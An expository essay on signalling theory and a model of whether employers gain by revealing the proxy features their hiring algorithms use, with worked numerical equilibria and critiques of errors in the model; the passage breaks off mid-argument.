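# Gaming a Proxy or Improving the Real Feature: A Signalling Model of Hiring under Transparent and Opaque Rules

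## Signals, proxies and the employer's problem

Signalling theory is the branch of economics that studies how people convey, or fail to convey, what they know about themselves through things that others can see. Its standard setting is hiring. An employer wants talented workers but cannot see talent until somebody has been in the job for a while, so the employer has to rely on the application. Some details in it bear directly on the work, such as a degree in the right subject, which probably makes a person better at the job. Other details do nothing for the work but are more common among talented people. An employer with enough past records, or with an algorithm trained on them, will find those details too.

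Wang, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Transparency With Strategic Users*, give the example of an employer who favours applicants with glasses. If talented applicants are more likely to wear glasses, then glasses help the employer choose, as long as applicants don't know that they count. Once applicants find out, anyone can buy a pair. Firms commonly give this reason for keeping their selection rules secret, and Wang and colleagues built a mathematical model to assess it. They took most of its components from earlier work on signalling, especially the economist Michael Spence's account of what a degree is for.

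### Spence's job market

In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) divided an applicant's visible characteristics into signals, such as education, which the applicant can change at some cost, and indices, such as age, which the applicant cannot change. Spence asked when an employer can learn anything from a signal, given that every applicant wants to look talented.

His numerical example has two types of applicant. An L type (low talent) produces 1 for the employer and an H type (high talent) produces 2. Applicants can choose any amount of education, y, which teaches them nothing. It costs an L type y and an H type y/2, counting time and tedium as well as money. The employer pays each applicant what it expects that applicant to produce.

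Suppose the employer believes that anyone with at least y\* units of education is an H type and that everyone else is an L type. The wage is then 2 at or above the threshold and 1 below it, so a sensible applicant buys either no education or exactly y\*. An L type who buys y\* ends up with 2 − y\*, compared with 1 for buying none, so L types buy none if y\* is above 1. An H type who buys y\* ends up with 2 − y\*/2, which is more than 1 if y\* is below 2. Any threshold between 1 and 2 therefore leads H types to buy y\* and L types to buy none. New hires turn out as the employer expected, and nobody has a reason to change what they do, which makes this an equilibrium. Economists call it a *separating* equilibrium because the two types act differently.

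Education separates the two types only because it costs them different amounts. If it cost both types y, L types would stay away only when y\* was above 1 and H types would buy it only when y\* was below 1, so no threshold would separate them. Even a difference in cost may not be enough. Spence pointed out that if education came only in lumps of 1 and 3 units, 3 units would be too expensive for H types and 1 unit would not set them apart from L types.

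The model has other equilibria, depending on what the employer believes. Suppose half the applicants are L types, so the average applicant produces 1.5. If the threshold stays at 1.5 but the employer regards people without education as average rather than as L types, those people earn 1.5. An H type who bought education would end up with 1.25, so nobody buys any. This is a *pooling* equilibrium, in which the types act alike and the employer learns nothing. The types can also pool by all buying the same amount of education. If the employer takes everyone below a threshold of 0.4 for an L type and everyone at or above it for average, all applicants buy 0.4 units to avoid the lower wage. Spence concluded that a job requirement can persist indefinitely while conveying no information.

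In a *mixed* equilibrium at least one type randomises. There is also one with Spence's numbers. If the threshold is 0.75, and every H type and one in three L types buy education, then three quarters of educated workers are H types and all educated workers earn 1.75. An L type gets 1 after costs, with or without education.

| Equilibrium | Threshold | Who buys education | H type's wage less cost | L type's wage less cost |
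|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separating | 1.5 | H types | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| Pooling without education | 1.5 | Nobody | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Pooling on education | 0.4 | Everybody | 1.30 | 1.10 |
| Mixed | 0.75 | All H types, a third of L types | 1.38 | 1.00 |

With these proportions, both types do best when nobody signals. H types can gain from signalling only when they are a minority, because the average wage is then far below their value. Raising the threshold from, say, 1.2 to 1.8 does not improve the sorting, and it leaves H types worse off because they must signal more for the same result.

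### Beliefs, and what to make of a surprise

Spence described his equilibria as self-confirming beliefs, in a loop where the employer hires, observes how people perform, revises the beliefs and hires again. As Noldeke and van Damme (1990) noted, he did not set the problem up explicitly as a game. Later writers did, and the usual solution concept is now the *perfect Bayesian equilibrium*. In this equilibrium, each applicant does the best they can given how the employer will respond, and the employer does the best they can given their beliefs about each applicant's type. Those beliefs must follow from what applicants do, by the ordinary rules of probability. In the mixed case above, 50 H types and about 17 L types out of 100 applicants buy education, so an employer who sees education must put the chance of an H type at 50 in 67, or three quarters. If the employer believed it was 90%, the outcome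 would not be an equilibrium.

But the employer can't use the rules of probability to interpret an action that nobody takes. Suppose no applicant ever buys education, and then one turns up with a degree. The definition lets the employer believe anything about this applicant, including that they are an L type with odd tastes. Such beliefs can sustain a pooling equilibrium. If a degree would not impress the employer, nobody gets one, so the employer never finds out whether the belief was wrong.

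Many economists find this too permissive. The *intuitive criterion*, which In-Koo Cho and David Kreps proposed in 1987, restricts what an employer may believe after an unexpected action. If one type could not gain from the action even under the employer's most favourable response, the employer should rule that type out. Suppose that, in the equilibrium where nobody buys education and everyone earns 1.5, an applicant appears with 0.8 units. The most favourable response is a wage of 2, which would leave an L type with 1.2, less than 1.5, and an H type with 1.6. Only an H type could gain, so the employer should conclude that the applicant is one. H types will then start buying 0.8 units, so pooling is no longer an equilibrium.

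The same reasoning rules out wasteful separation. At a threshold of 1.5, an H type could stop at 1.1 units and still convince the employer, because an L type would lose by copying. According to Noldeke and van Damme, Cho and Kreps showed that only the separating equilibrium with the lowest threshold survives. In Spence's example, that threshold is 1, where L types are indifferent between copying and not copying.

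If only one applicant in a hundred is an L type, everyone earns 1.99 when nobody gets an education. The criterion rules out this outcome and selects the one where H types end up with 1.5 and L types with 1. It seems odd that a one per cent chance of hiring the wrong person should push a whole market into an arrangement that everybody likes less. The criterion is probably better understood as an argument about which beliefs are reasonable than as a forecast. The problem of deciding which equilibrium people will play when several exist is called *equilibrium selection*. The same problem arises in the hiring model, where the same costs can also support more than one outcome.

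### When education also teaches

Spence assumed that education does not make workers more productive, to show that it could raise their wages anyway. He added that it might also make them more productive. Weiss (1983), in *A Sorting-cum-Learning Model of Education*, combined the two roles. In his model, schooling makes people more productive and also sorts them, because people who learn easily stay in school longer. Wang and colleagues borrowed this double role for their model.

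Spence's numbers give a rough idea of the consequences, though Weiss's own model is richer. If the threshold stays at 1.5 and education at that level adds 0.4 to the output of anyone who gets it, an educated H type produces and earns 2.4. An L type who copied would end up with 0.9, still less than 1, so only H types get educated, and the employer gets more productive workers as well. If education adds 0.6 instead, copying would leave an L type with 1.1, so L types begin to buy education. This continues until about one in nine of them has it and the wage for educated applicants has fallen from 2.6 to 2.5. Education is then more valuable as training but slightly less reliable as a sign of talent. Spence had already noted that if education is very productive relative to its cost, everyone invests in it and it may stop working as a signal.

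There is evidence that schooling teaches less than one might expect. Weiss (1995), in *Human Capital vs. Signalling Explanations of Wages*, discussed Joseph Altonji's work on Americans who finished high school in 1972. Altonji estimated how much a student would later earn after taking none of the usual courses. He found that the courses had no effect on earnings, or a slightly negative one, even 13 years later. Weiss regarded this as strong evidence against the idea that people with more secondary schooling earn more because of what they learned there. He allowed that habits from primary school, such as punctuality and perseverance, might account for the pattern, and that high-school courses did seem to increase the returns to later study. These findings do not show what a professional qualification does for a particular job, but they suggest that the productive effect of education should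 not be taken for granted. Much of the hiring model depends on the size of that effect.

### Gaming, improvement and Goodhart's law

Wang (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Economics*, calls the degree a *causal* feature and the glasses a *correlational* one, or proxy. An applicant who works on a causal feature becomes more productive, which is *improvement*. An applicant who changes a correlational feature to get hired becomes no more productive, which is *gaming*, and the effort is wasted from society's point of view. (In the 2020 draft, "gaming" sometimes covers both features, but the narrower use is more helpful.) In practice, improvement and gaming can often raise the same number. Wang cites a 2019 model by Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan in which a student can raise an exam score by studying or by cheating, and the teacher sees only the score. The hiring model avoids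 this complication by giving each kind of effort its own feature.

The fear of gaming is often summed up by Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. Wang and colleagues quote it as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". They mention that this fear leads Fair Isaac, which produces American credit scores, to keep its exact formula secret, and Google to keep changing its secret search ranking so that businesses cannot work out how to climb it.

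Spence's analysis shows where Goodhart's law holds and where it fails. In his separating equilibrium the degree is a target, since every H type gets one purely to reach the higher wage, but it remains a perfect measure of talent because L types find it too expensive to copy. While the employer's interest in glasses is secret, applicants cannot deliberately match what the employer is looking for, so glasses work like one of Spence's indices. Revealing the rule turns them into a signal that costs everybody the same small amount and therefore cannot separate the types. Goodhart's law thus applies in full to the proxy, while whether the degree stays informative depends on how much more it costs an L type than an H type.

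### The hiring model and its question

Wang and her co-authors, Yan Huang, Stefanus Jasin and Param Vir Singh, circulated their draft in August 2020. *Algorithmic Transparency with Strategic Users*, the journal version (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2023), appeared in *Management Science*, and the work became the opening chapter of Wang's doctoral dissertation at Carnegie Mellon University in April 2024. The core of the model stayed the same, but some of the surrounding analysis changed. The draft uses Nash equilibrium, which requires only that nobody gains by changing course alone. In the dissertation, Wang uses perfect Bayesian equilibrium and adds a separate analysis of an employer with commitment, who can bind themselves in advance to announced hiring odds. She also treats three extensions, in which faking the proxy is expensive, the employer chooses the wage, or applicants misjudge how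 informative the proxy is. At least some of the extensions are older than the dissertation, since the journal abstract mentions several.

The hiring model also differs from Spence's in how it sets wages. Spence's employer pays every worker their expected output, and so earns nothing extra from sorting applicants well. In the hiring model, the wage is fixed and the employer decides only whom to hire. Each good hire brings a profit and each bad one a loss, so it is possible to compare the employer's profit when the proxy is secret with its profit when the proxy is public.

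Wang and colleagues concluded that an employer can sometimes gain by revealing its proxy, even though this destroys the proxy. They reached this conclusion under assumptions that favour secrecy: the proxy takes almost no effort to fake, H types have no advantage in faking it, and everyone fakes it once they know what it is. Revealing the proxy can still help because of its effect on education. Spence worried that people would buy too much education, but an employer who benefits from educated workers has to worry that the best applicants will buy too little. A secret proxy may add to this problem by making H types less willing to invest in education. Wang points to a similar effect in a 2014 model by Brendan Daley and Brett Green, where informative grades make strong students less keen to pay for other, costlier signals because the grades already show their ability.

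The journal article's question is narrower than the public argument over secret algorithms. The article does not address privacy or competition, which Carnegie Mellon University's announcement of it, *Firm Managers May Benefit from Transparency in Machine-Learning Algorithms* (2022), lists among the reasons a firm might keep its rules secret.

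## The hiring model and its assumptions

The model has one employer and many applicants. A share θ of them are H types and the rest are L types. Applicants know their own type, but the employer doesn't. In the running example θ is 0.4, so 40 out of every 100 applicants are H types and 60 are L types.

The employer sees whether an applicant has an education and whether they have the proxy. Wang and colleagues treat both as yes-or-no features, which gives four groups:

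- Group A has the proxy but no education.
- Group B has both.
- Group C has neither.
- Group D has an education but no proxy.

Under an opaque rule, a share λ of H types and a share 1 − λ of L types have the proxy. The proxy is useless at λ = 0.5, because it is equally common in both types, and identifies talent perfectly at λ = 1. The example uses λ = 0.8.

| Per 100 applicants | H types | L types | Total | H share |
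|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the proxy | 32 | 12 | 44 | 0.73 |
| Without the proxy | 8 | 48 | 56 | 0.14 |

If nobody gets an education, the first row is group A and the second is group C. If everybody gets one, the rows are groups B and D.

Using a single number, λ, for both types keeps the algebra short but excludes many ordinary proxies. If 30% of talented people and 20% of others wear glasses, no value of λ fits, because the model requires the two shares to add up to 100%.

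### The order of moves

The employer first chooses between an opaque and a transparent rule, and applicants know which it chose. Under an opaque rule, applicants decide whether to get an education, and the employer then looks at both features and decides whom to hire. Under a transparent rule, the employer reveals the proxy before applicants make their decisions.

In both cases the employer hires last, choosing whoever looks profitable at that point, whatever it may have announced earlier. Wang leaves commitment out of the main model because an employer that could bind itself to published odds would gain a first-mover advantage, and might prefer transparency for that reason alone. She wanted to know whether transparency could benefit the employer without that advantage.

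Applicants can't influence the employer either, because each is one of many and doesn't expect their own choice of education to change the hiring rule. Wang suggests that a real employer might arrive at this situation through a loop like Spence's, retraining its algorithm each time applicants adapt to it, until neither side has a reason to change. The model covers only the end of this process, so it doesn't show whether the process would reach that point or how many bad hires the employer would make along the way.

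### Who is worth hiring

An uneducated L type produces nothing. Talent adds α to a worker's output and education adds β, so an educated H type produces α + β. The wage, R, is the same for every worker and under both rules. In the example, R is 1, α is 2 and β is 0.5. Because R is 1, amounts are in multiples of the wage.

| Employer's profit per hire | No education | Education |
|---|---|---|
| H type | α − R = 1 | α + β − R = 1.5 |
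| L type | −R = −1 | β − R = −0.5 |

Education reduces the loss from hiring an L type but doesn't make the hire profitable. It also adds the same amount to everyone's output, which is a simplification, since talented people might well get more out of a course.

The employer cannot see who is who, so it has to judge each group by its average. Suppose a share s of a group are H types. If the group has no education, its members produce sα on average, and hiring them pays if sα is more than R, or

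s > R/α.

If the group has an education, its members produce sα + β on average, and hiring them pays if

s > (R − β)/α.

In the example, the two hiring cut-offs are 0.5 and 0.25. Without education, the profit on one H type covers the loss on one L type, so at least half the group must be talented. With education, an H type brings in 1.5 and an L type loses 0.5, so the profit on one H type covers the loss on three L types, and at least a quarter of the group must be talented.

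The employer hires everyone in a group above its cut-off and nobody in a group below it. It breaks even on hires from a group exactly at the cut-off, so it may hire any fraction of that group. The mixed equilibria in later sections depend on groups that end up exactly at the cut-off.

Write P_A, P_B, P_C and P_D for the chances that the employer hires someone from each group. Its total profit is the sum over the four groups of

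P × [(number of H types) × (profit on an H type) + (number of L types) × (profit on an L type)].

When no applicant has an education, an employer that hires group A gains 32 from its H types and loses 12 on its L types, a profit of 20 per 100 applicants. Hiring group C would lose 40. The employer therefore hires only group A, knowing that 12 of the 44 are L types. Without the proxy, it would have to hire everyone or no one, and it would hire no one because hiring everyone would lose 20. The proxy is therefore worth 20 per 100 applicants when none of them has an education.

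The model sets no limit on the number of hires, so L types never take places from H types. They can harm H types only by joining their group and lowering its share of H types below the cut-off. This assumption suits a large call centre or a lender with plenty of money better than a firm with three vacancies, which would have to rank its applicants.

### Who can acquire the proxy

Two assumptions about behaviour separate the opaque rule from the transparent one. The first is that nobody can target the proxy under an opaque rule. Applicants know λ and know that the employer uses a proxy, but they do not know which feature it is, so they do not know whether they have it. An H type who lacks the proxy cannot tell that a degree would be especially useful to them, so all H types face the same decision about education, and so do all L types.

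Some proxies might be this hard to guess. SiliconANGLE's *Big Data Says Always Trust an Ex-Con in your Call Center* (2013) reported that Evolv, a workforce-analytics company, had found that, in a group of 30,000 employees, those who used Chrome or Firefox performed better and stayed longer than those who used the browser that came with their computer. Evolv was not sure why. Few applicants would have suspected that their browser counted, and anyone who found out could have switched in minutes.

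Wang's dissertation gives a second interpretation of λ. Applicants who don't know the proxy may try to improve as many features that are easy to change as they can, and λ is then the chance that an H type improves the right one. The algebra is the same, but this version is harder to defend because it gives no reason why talented people should be better at finding a feature they don't know about. If λ depends on guessing, it would also probably change as applicants learned more about what employers look for. It seems safer to treat λ as the natural link between talent and something like a choice of browser.

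Researchers in strategic classification, the branch of computer science that studies how to classify people who adapt to the classifier, usually assume the opposite, that everyone knows the rule. *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (2026) covers a case in between, where people know the possible rules but not which one applies. Many job applicants are probably in that position, and a later section considers what they might do.

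The second assumption is that everybody acquires the proxy under a transparent rule, because it costs both types next to nothing. Groups C and D then disappear, and the employer can only distinguish uneducated applicants (group E in Wang and colleagues' notation) from educated ones (group F). If everyone makes the same choice about education, all applicants are in one group, and the share of H types in it is θ, or 0.4.

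If everyone has the proxy, it no longer helps the employer, but people may still pay for it because of what the employer would believe about someone who applied without it. If the employer took such a person for an L type, it would reject them, so the proxy would be worth at least a penny to anyone who could expect a job with it. Since nobody applies without the proxy, the employer never tests that belief, and the proxy becomes one of Spence's empty job requirements.

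### What an education is worth to an applicant

An applicant who gets the job earns R, and one who doesn't earns nothing. Education costs an H type C_H and an L type C_L, where C_H is the smaller, and applicants bear that cost whether or not the employer hires them. The negligible cost of the proxy drops out, which leaves these expected payoffs:

| Applicant | With education | Without education |
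|---|---|---|
| H type, opaque rule | R[λP_B + (1 − λ)P_D] − C_H | R[λP_A + (1 − λ)P_C] |
| L type, opaque rule | R[(1 − λ)P_B + λP_D] − C_L | R[(1 − λ)P_A + λP_C] |
| Either type, transparent rule | R × P_F − own cost | R × P_E |

The terms in square brackets are the chances of getting the job. For example, an educated H type has the proxy and is in group B with probability λ, and is otherwise in group D.

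Applicants get an education if it raises their expected wage by more than it costs. If the employer hired on the proxy alone, an H type would get the job 80% of the time and an L type 20% of the time, with or without a degree, so nobody would pay for one. If the employer hired on education alone, a degree would be worth a full wage to both types, so only the difference in cost could separate them.

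Much of the difference between transparent and opaque rules comes from whether education improves both types' chances equally. Under a transparent rule it always does, as in Spence's market. An opaque rule can make education worth more to one type than to the other, because H types are more likely to have the proxy already.

### Three restrictions on the numbers

Wang and colleagues restrict α and β to ranges where the employer has a real choice to make:

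1. 0 < β < R < α
2. R[θλ + (1 − θ)(1 − λ)]/(θλ) < α < R/θ
3. R − θα < β < R − αθ(1 − λ)/[θ(1 − λ) + (1 − θ)λ]

Under the first assumption, an H type is always worth the wage and an L type never is, even with an education. This excludes jobs for which training can turn anyone into a good hire.

The second assumption concerns applicants without an education. In the example, it requires α to be between 1.375 and 2.5. If α were 1.3, the 44 people in group A would produce 41.6 and cost 44, so the employer would reject even applicants with the proxy, and education would be the only way to get a job. If α were 2.6, then under a transparent rule 100 uneducated applicants would produce 104 and cost 100, so the employer would hire them all and nobody would get an education, whatever it cost.

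The third assumption does the same for applicants who have an education, and requires β to be between 0.2 and about 0.714. Suppose everybody gets an education. If β were 0.1, then under a transparent rule 100 applicants would produce only 90, and the employer would hire none of them. If β were 0.8, then under an opaque rule even the 56 people in group D would produce 60.8 and be worth hiring. An education would then guarantee a job, so the employer would have no use for the proxy among educated applicants.

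The formulas are easier to remember as an ordering of H shares and cut-offs. Dividing through by α turns the second and third restrictions into

H share without the proxy < (R − β)/α < θ < R/α < H share with the proxy,

which in the example is 0.14 < 0.25 < 0.40 < 0.50 < 0.73. So when both types make the same choice about education, people with the proxy are worth hiring even without a degree, and people who lack the proxy are not worth hiring even with one. If the employer can't use the proxy, the average applicant is worth hiring only with a degree. The first restriction follows from this ordering and adds nothing to it. (One line of the authors' proofs places θ below the educated cut-off, contrary to the third restriction, but the argument there only needs θ to be below R/α.)

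These conditions are fairly demanding. If the other numbers in the example stay the same, λ must be above two thirds, so an H type must be more than twice as likely as an L type to have the proxy. In the example, λ is 0.8, which makes an H type four times as likely to have it, and I doubt that many trivial features are that informative. θ must be between 0.25 and 0.5, which excludes markets where most applicants are talented or very few are.

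Wang also considers values of β outside the third restriction. She finds that above the upper limit, the employer becomes indifferent between the two rules when everyone gets an education, and its preferences elsewhere stay the same. The lower limit matters more. Below it, if education costs L types less than the wage, L types get educated under a transparent rule only until the share of H types among educated applicants falls to the cut-off. Wang concludes that the employer's incentive to be transparent "weakly increases" in this case.

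That looks like a mistake. With β at 0.1, the educated cut-off is 0.45, so all 40 H types and about 49 of the 60 L types get an education. If the employer hires them, it gains 44 on the H types and loses 44 on the L types, so it makes no profit. Under an opaque rule it would still make one. Without commitment, then, an employer whose L types can get an education gains from transparency only if education adds enough to output. Altonji's findings on high-school courses, which Weiss discussed, suggest that some kinds of schooling would not.

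### Four pairs of education costs

The last numbers to choose are the costs of education. Like Spence's, they cover more than fees, so an education can cost an L type more than the job pays. The example uses four pairs of costs.

| Pair | C_H | C_L |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

Since the wage is 1, education is worthwhile if it raises the chance of getting a job by more than its cost. An H type with a cost of 0.4 gets an education if it raises that chance by more than 40 percentage points, and an H type at pair 4 needs an increase of more than 10 points. An L type at pair 1 would not get an education even if it turned certain rejection into a certain job. At pair 2, the same change would leave an L type 0.05 better off, and at pairs 3 and 4, an L type needs an increase of more than 60 points.

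## What applicants do when the hiring rule is opaque

Under an opaque rule, applicants decide only whether to get an education. All, some or none of the applicants of each type may get one, which makes nine combinations for the two types. A combination is an equilibrium if no single applicant would gain by switching, given that everyone else behaves as the combination describes and the employer hires from the groups whose mix of H and L types puts them above its cut-off.

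Three of the nine cases fail immediately. In two of them, only L types get an education, either all of them or some. An educated L type still produces less than the wage, so the employer hires nobody with an education, and the L types who paid for one gain nothing. In the third, every L type gets an education but only some H types do. Everyone without an education is then an H type, so the employer hires all of them, and an L type could get the job without paying for an education.

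### When everyone of a type acts alike

Suppose nobody gets an education. The employer hires the 44 people with the proxy and rejects the other 56, so an H type has an 80% chance of a job and an L type a 20% chance. Since nobody has an education, the employer has no experience of what educated applicants are like. Wang and colleagues assume that it would take one for an H type and hire them with or without the proxy. An education would then raise an H type's chance from 80% to 100%, which is worth 0.2, and an L type's from 20% to 100%, which is worth 0.8. Nobody switches if

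C_H ≥ (1 − λ)R and C_L ≥ λR.

Pairs 1 and 2 meet both conditions. The employer's profit is 20 per 100 applicants, or 0.20 per applicant. All profits below are per applicant.

Now suppose all H types get an education and no L types do. Education identifies talent perfectly, so the employer hires everyone who has one and ignores the proxy. An H type ends up with R − C_H, compared with nothing for dropping out of education, and an L type who copied would also be certain of the job. Nobody switches if

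C_H ≤ R and C_L ≥ R.

Only pair 1 qualifies. This is Spence's separating equilibrium with a fixed wage. The employer earns 0.60, the most it can earn with these applicants, because it hires every H type, all of them educated, and no L types.

If both types get an education, everyone is in group B or group D. The share of H types is 0.73 in group B and 0.14 in group D, and the cut-off for educated applicants is 0.25, so the employer hires group B only. Assume that it would take anyone without an education for an L type and reject them. An H type then gets an 80% chance of a job from an education and an L type gets a 20% chance, so nobody switches if

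C_L ≤ (1 − λ)R.

H types need C_H to be at most λR, which follows because education costs them less than it costs L types. None of the four pairs has education costs this low. If education cost H types 0.1 and L types 0.15, their average payoffs would be 0.70 and 0.05, and the employer would earn 0.42. The employer would reject more than half the applicants, all of them educated, because of a feature such as their choice of browser.

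### Why the proxy puts H types off education

At pair 1, there is an equilibrium in which no H type buys an education, even though it costs them 0.4 and could lead to a job that pays 1. Four in five H types would get the job without it. Because H types don't know whether they have the proxy, they decide based on their average chance of getting the job, which an education raises by only 20 percentage points.

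The employer loses 0.40 per applicant compared with the separating equilibrium at the same costs. Half of that, 0.20, is the extra output that 40 educated H types would have produced. Another 0.12 is the loss on the 12 L types who happen to have the proxy. The remaining 0.08 is the profit the employer misses by rejecting 8 H types who lack the proxy, not counting the extra output from educating them.

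A more informative proxy gives H types even less reason to get an education. When nobody else has one, the most an H type would pay for an education is (1 − λ)R, which falls from 0.3 to 0.1 as λ rises from 0.7 to 0.9. The limit for L types, whom the employer doesn't want, is λR. It rises with λ because a better proxy makes them less likely to get the job without an education.

Economists had found a similar effect in models where the extra information is a grade. *Market signaling with grades* (Daley and Green, 2014) studies a market in which employers see both a costly signal, such as a further degree, and a grade that reflects the sender's type with some error. If grades are informative enough relative to the difference between the two types' signalling costs, the paper's refinements rule out separating equilibria. Everyone then sends the same signal if there are enough H types, and otherwise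 the types pool partially. As Wang and colleagues explain it, H types can rely on their grades, while L types become keener to send other costly signals to draw attention away from their grades.

In Spence's market, the intuitive criterion selects costly separation even when L types are rare. Daley and Green's model also avoids this result, and its outcome approaches the one with no hidden information when grades are informative.

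In Kellogg Insight's *the surprising importance of grades*, an article about an earlier version of the paper, Green applied the idea to car warranties. Honda offered a less generous warranty than Hyundai, although reviewers rated their latest cars about equally reliable. Green explained that Honda already had a reputation from years of ratings, so it did not need an expensive warranty to prove its quality. He also predicted that students at business schools that conceal grades would spend more on other ways of standing out. He considered that spending wasteful, so he thought grades were beneficial. But in the hiring model, education raises output, so the employer may be worse off when applicants get less of it.

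In *Information Validates the Prior*, Kartik, Lee and Suen (2020) derived a more general version. Their senders can exaggerate at a cost, and the receiver has some information of its own. A sender who creates too favourable an impression expects the receiver's information to correct it, and expects more correction the better that information is. Senders therefore gain less from exaggerating, and every type ends up better off because they all incur less of the cost. This result holds even when the senders' behaviour fully reveals their types. The hiring model is less flexible because applicants either get an education or don't. In the separating equilibrium at pair 1, the proxy has no effect, because H types cannot get slightly less education and rely on the proxy for the rest. They can only forgo education entirely, which makes sense only if the employer is willing to hire people without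 it.

### When one type randomises

In other equilibria, some members of a type get an education and others don't. It makes no difference whether each person tosses a weighted coin or a fixed share of the type chooses education, as long as both choices leave them equally well off. If one choice were better, everyone of that type would switch to it.

Suppose only some H types get an education, and no L types do. The employer hires everyone with an education, so at a cost of 0.4 an educated H type ends up with 0.6. An H type without one must do equally well. They have the proxy 80% of the time, so the employer has to hire people in group A with a probability of 0.75, because 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. In general,

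P_A = (1 − C_H/R)/λ.

The employer will hire some members of group A and reject others only if it breaks even on them, which requires exactly half of the group to be H types. Group A always contains 12 L types, so 12 of the 32 H types with the proxy (37.5%) must have skipped education. H types don't know whether they have the proxy, so the same proportion of those without it skip education too. In total, 15 of the 40 H types have no education and 25 do. The employer breaks even on group A and makes 1.5 on each of the 25 educated H types, for an average profit of 0.375 per applicant.

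The equilibrium also requires that L types have no reason to get an education. Without one, an L type has a 20% chance of having the proxy and, with the proxy, a 75% chance of being hired, for an expected payoff of 0.15. With an education, an L type would certainly be hired, for a payoff of 1 − C_L. That payoff is negative at pair 1 and 0.05 at pair 2, both below 0.15, so L types don't get an education and the equilibrium exists at both pairs.

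The other possibility is that all H types get an education and some L types join them. Group D contains 8 H types, and the employer breaks even on it when a quarter of its members are H types, so it must also contain 24 L types. There are 48 L types without the proxy, which means that half of all L types get an education. Group B then has 32 H types and 6 L types, and the employer hires all of them. It hires people from group D with whatever probability makes an education worth exactly its cost to an L type:

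P_D = [C_L − (1 − λ)R]/(λR).

At pair 2 that is about 0.94, and at pairs 3 and 4 it is 0.5. The employer makes 48 on the H types in group B, loses 3 on the L types there, and breaks even on group D, so it earns 0.45. This equilibrium exists when C_L is between (1 − λ)R and R. If C_L is below that range, every L type gets an education, and if it is above, none does.

If education becomes more expensive for L types, just as many of them still get educated, but the employer hires more people from group D. The number of L types who get educated has to leave the employer indifferent about hiring from group D, so it depends on what the employer earns from that group, which L types' costs do not affect. The employer, in turn, has to hire often enough to leave L types indifferent about getting educated, so it hires more when their education costs more.

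### Several equilibria at the same costs

Pairs 1 and 2 each have three equilibria. The last two columns of the table give each type's average wage minus its spending on education.

| Pair | Who gets an education | Employer | H type | L type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nobody | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 25 of 40 H types | 0.375 | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| 1 | All H types | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| 2 | Nobody | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
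| 2 | 25 of 40 H types | 0.375 | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| 2 | All H types, half of L types | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.00 |

For each pair, the three rows have the same applicants, applicant costs, proxy and wage, and differ only in expectations. At pair 1, if H types expect the employer to hire on the proxy, they stay out of education, and the employer then hires on the proxy. If H types expect the employer to reject everyone without an education, they get one, and the employer is then right to reject the rest.

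The middle row for each pair is probably a tipping point. If 26 H types got an education instead of 25, fewer than half the people in group A would be H types, and the employer would stop hiring from it. The remaining H types would have no chance of a job without an education, so they would get one too. If only 24 got one, hiring from group A would be profitable, and the employer would hire everyone in it. H types would then get 0.8 without an education and 0.6 with one, so they would give it up. If the two sides adjusted to each other step by step, a small disturbance would send the market to one of the other two rows.

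Wang and colleagues need a single prediction for each pair of costs, so they choose the equilibrium that is best for both types of applicant. They favor the applicants because applicants move first. Many games have no such equilibrium because each type prefers a different one, but this game does, and at pairs 1 and 2 it is the one where nobody gets an education. In her dissertation, Wang first discards any equilibrium that fails the intuitive criterion. She also compares the rule of choosing the applicants' best equilibrium with the "undefeated" criterion that George Mailath and colleagues proposed in 1993.

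Applicants gain little from moving first if they can't coordinate. In the separating equilibrium, an H type who drops out of education alone is grouped with the L types and gets nothing. For the H types to gain, all 40 would have to drop out at about the same time, and the employer would have to notice that applicants with the proxy but no education had become worth hiring. The undefeated criterion doesn't produce this shift either, because it restricts the employer's beliefs about actions that nobody takes in the current equilibrium, and in the separating equilibrium some applicants already choose each of the two options.

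The market's history may be a better guide to the outcome. Suppose the employer hired on education alone for years, only H types got educated, and the employer then found the proxy in its records. All the uneducated applicants would be L types, so the proxy would add no information and H types would keep getting educated. If the employer instead began with the proxy in a market where nobody was educated, nobody would have a reason to get an education. A case could be made for either outcome, but at both pairs the selection rule picks the one in which an opaque employer earns least, which makes transparency look better.

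### Moderate costs

At pair 3, an education costs an H type 0.4 and an L type 0.6. Wang and colleagues predict that some H types but no L types will get an education here. They make the same prediction wherever C_H is at least (1 − λ)R and C_L is below λR, which in the example means C_H is at least 0.2 and C_L is below 0.8.

The prediction fails for L types. C_H is the same as at pairs 1 and 2, so the employer again hires group A with probability 0.75, and an uneducated L type expects 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.15. An educated L type is certain to be hired, because the employer believes that all educated applicants are H types, and ends up with 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. L types would therefore start getting an education.

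The mistake seems to be a reversed inequality. L types stay out of education if R − C_L is no more than (1 − λ)P_A R. Substituting the formula for P_A and rearranging gives, for any C_L below R,

(R − C_H)/(R − C_L) ≥ λ/(1 − λ).

The final inequality in the 2020 draft has ≤, but the line above it implies ≥. In the example, the right-hand side is 4. The left-hand side is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 at pair 3, so the printed condition holds even though the equilibrium should not exist there. At pair 2 the left-hand side is 0.6/0.05 = 12, so the condition fails even though the equilibrium does exist.

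This matters more than a misprint usually would. H types randomise only if C_H is at least (1 − λ)R, and in that case the corrected inequality requires C_L to be at least λR. Those are exactly the conditions for the equilibrium where nobody gets an education, which both types prefer. The paper's selection rule should therefore never predict the equilibrium in which only some H types get an education. Wang's dissertation still assigns that equilibrium a separate region and compares the employer's profits there under the two hiring rules.

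One possibility at pair 3 is that all H types and half the L types get an education, as at pair 2. The employer then hires half of group D, an educated H type gets 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.5, L types get nothing on average, and the employer earns 0.45.

There is also an equilibrium in which both types randomise over whether to get an education. Education costs L types more, so it must raise their chance of being hired by more than it raises H types' chance. This is possible even if L types' chances are lower than H types' both with and without an education. Wang and colleagues mistakenly rule out this equilibrium whatever education costs, arguing that L types would need a better chance of being hired than H types to make up for their higher cost, and that no employer would offer them that.

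Suppose the employer hires everyone in group B, two thirds of groups A and D, and nobody in group C.

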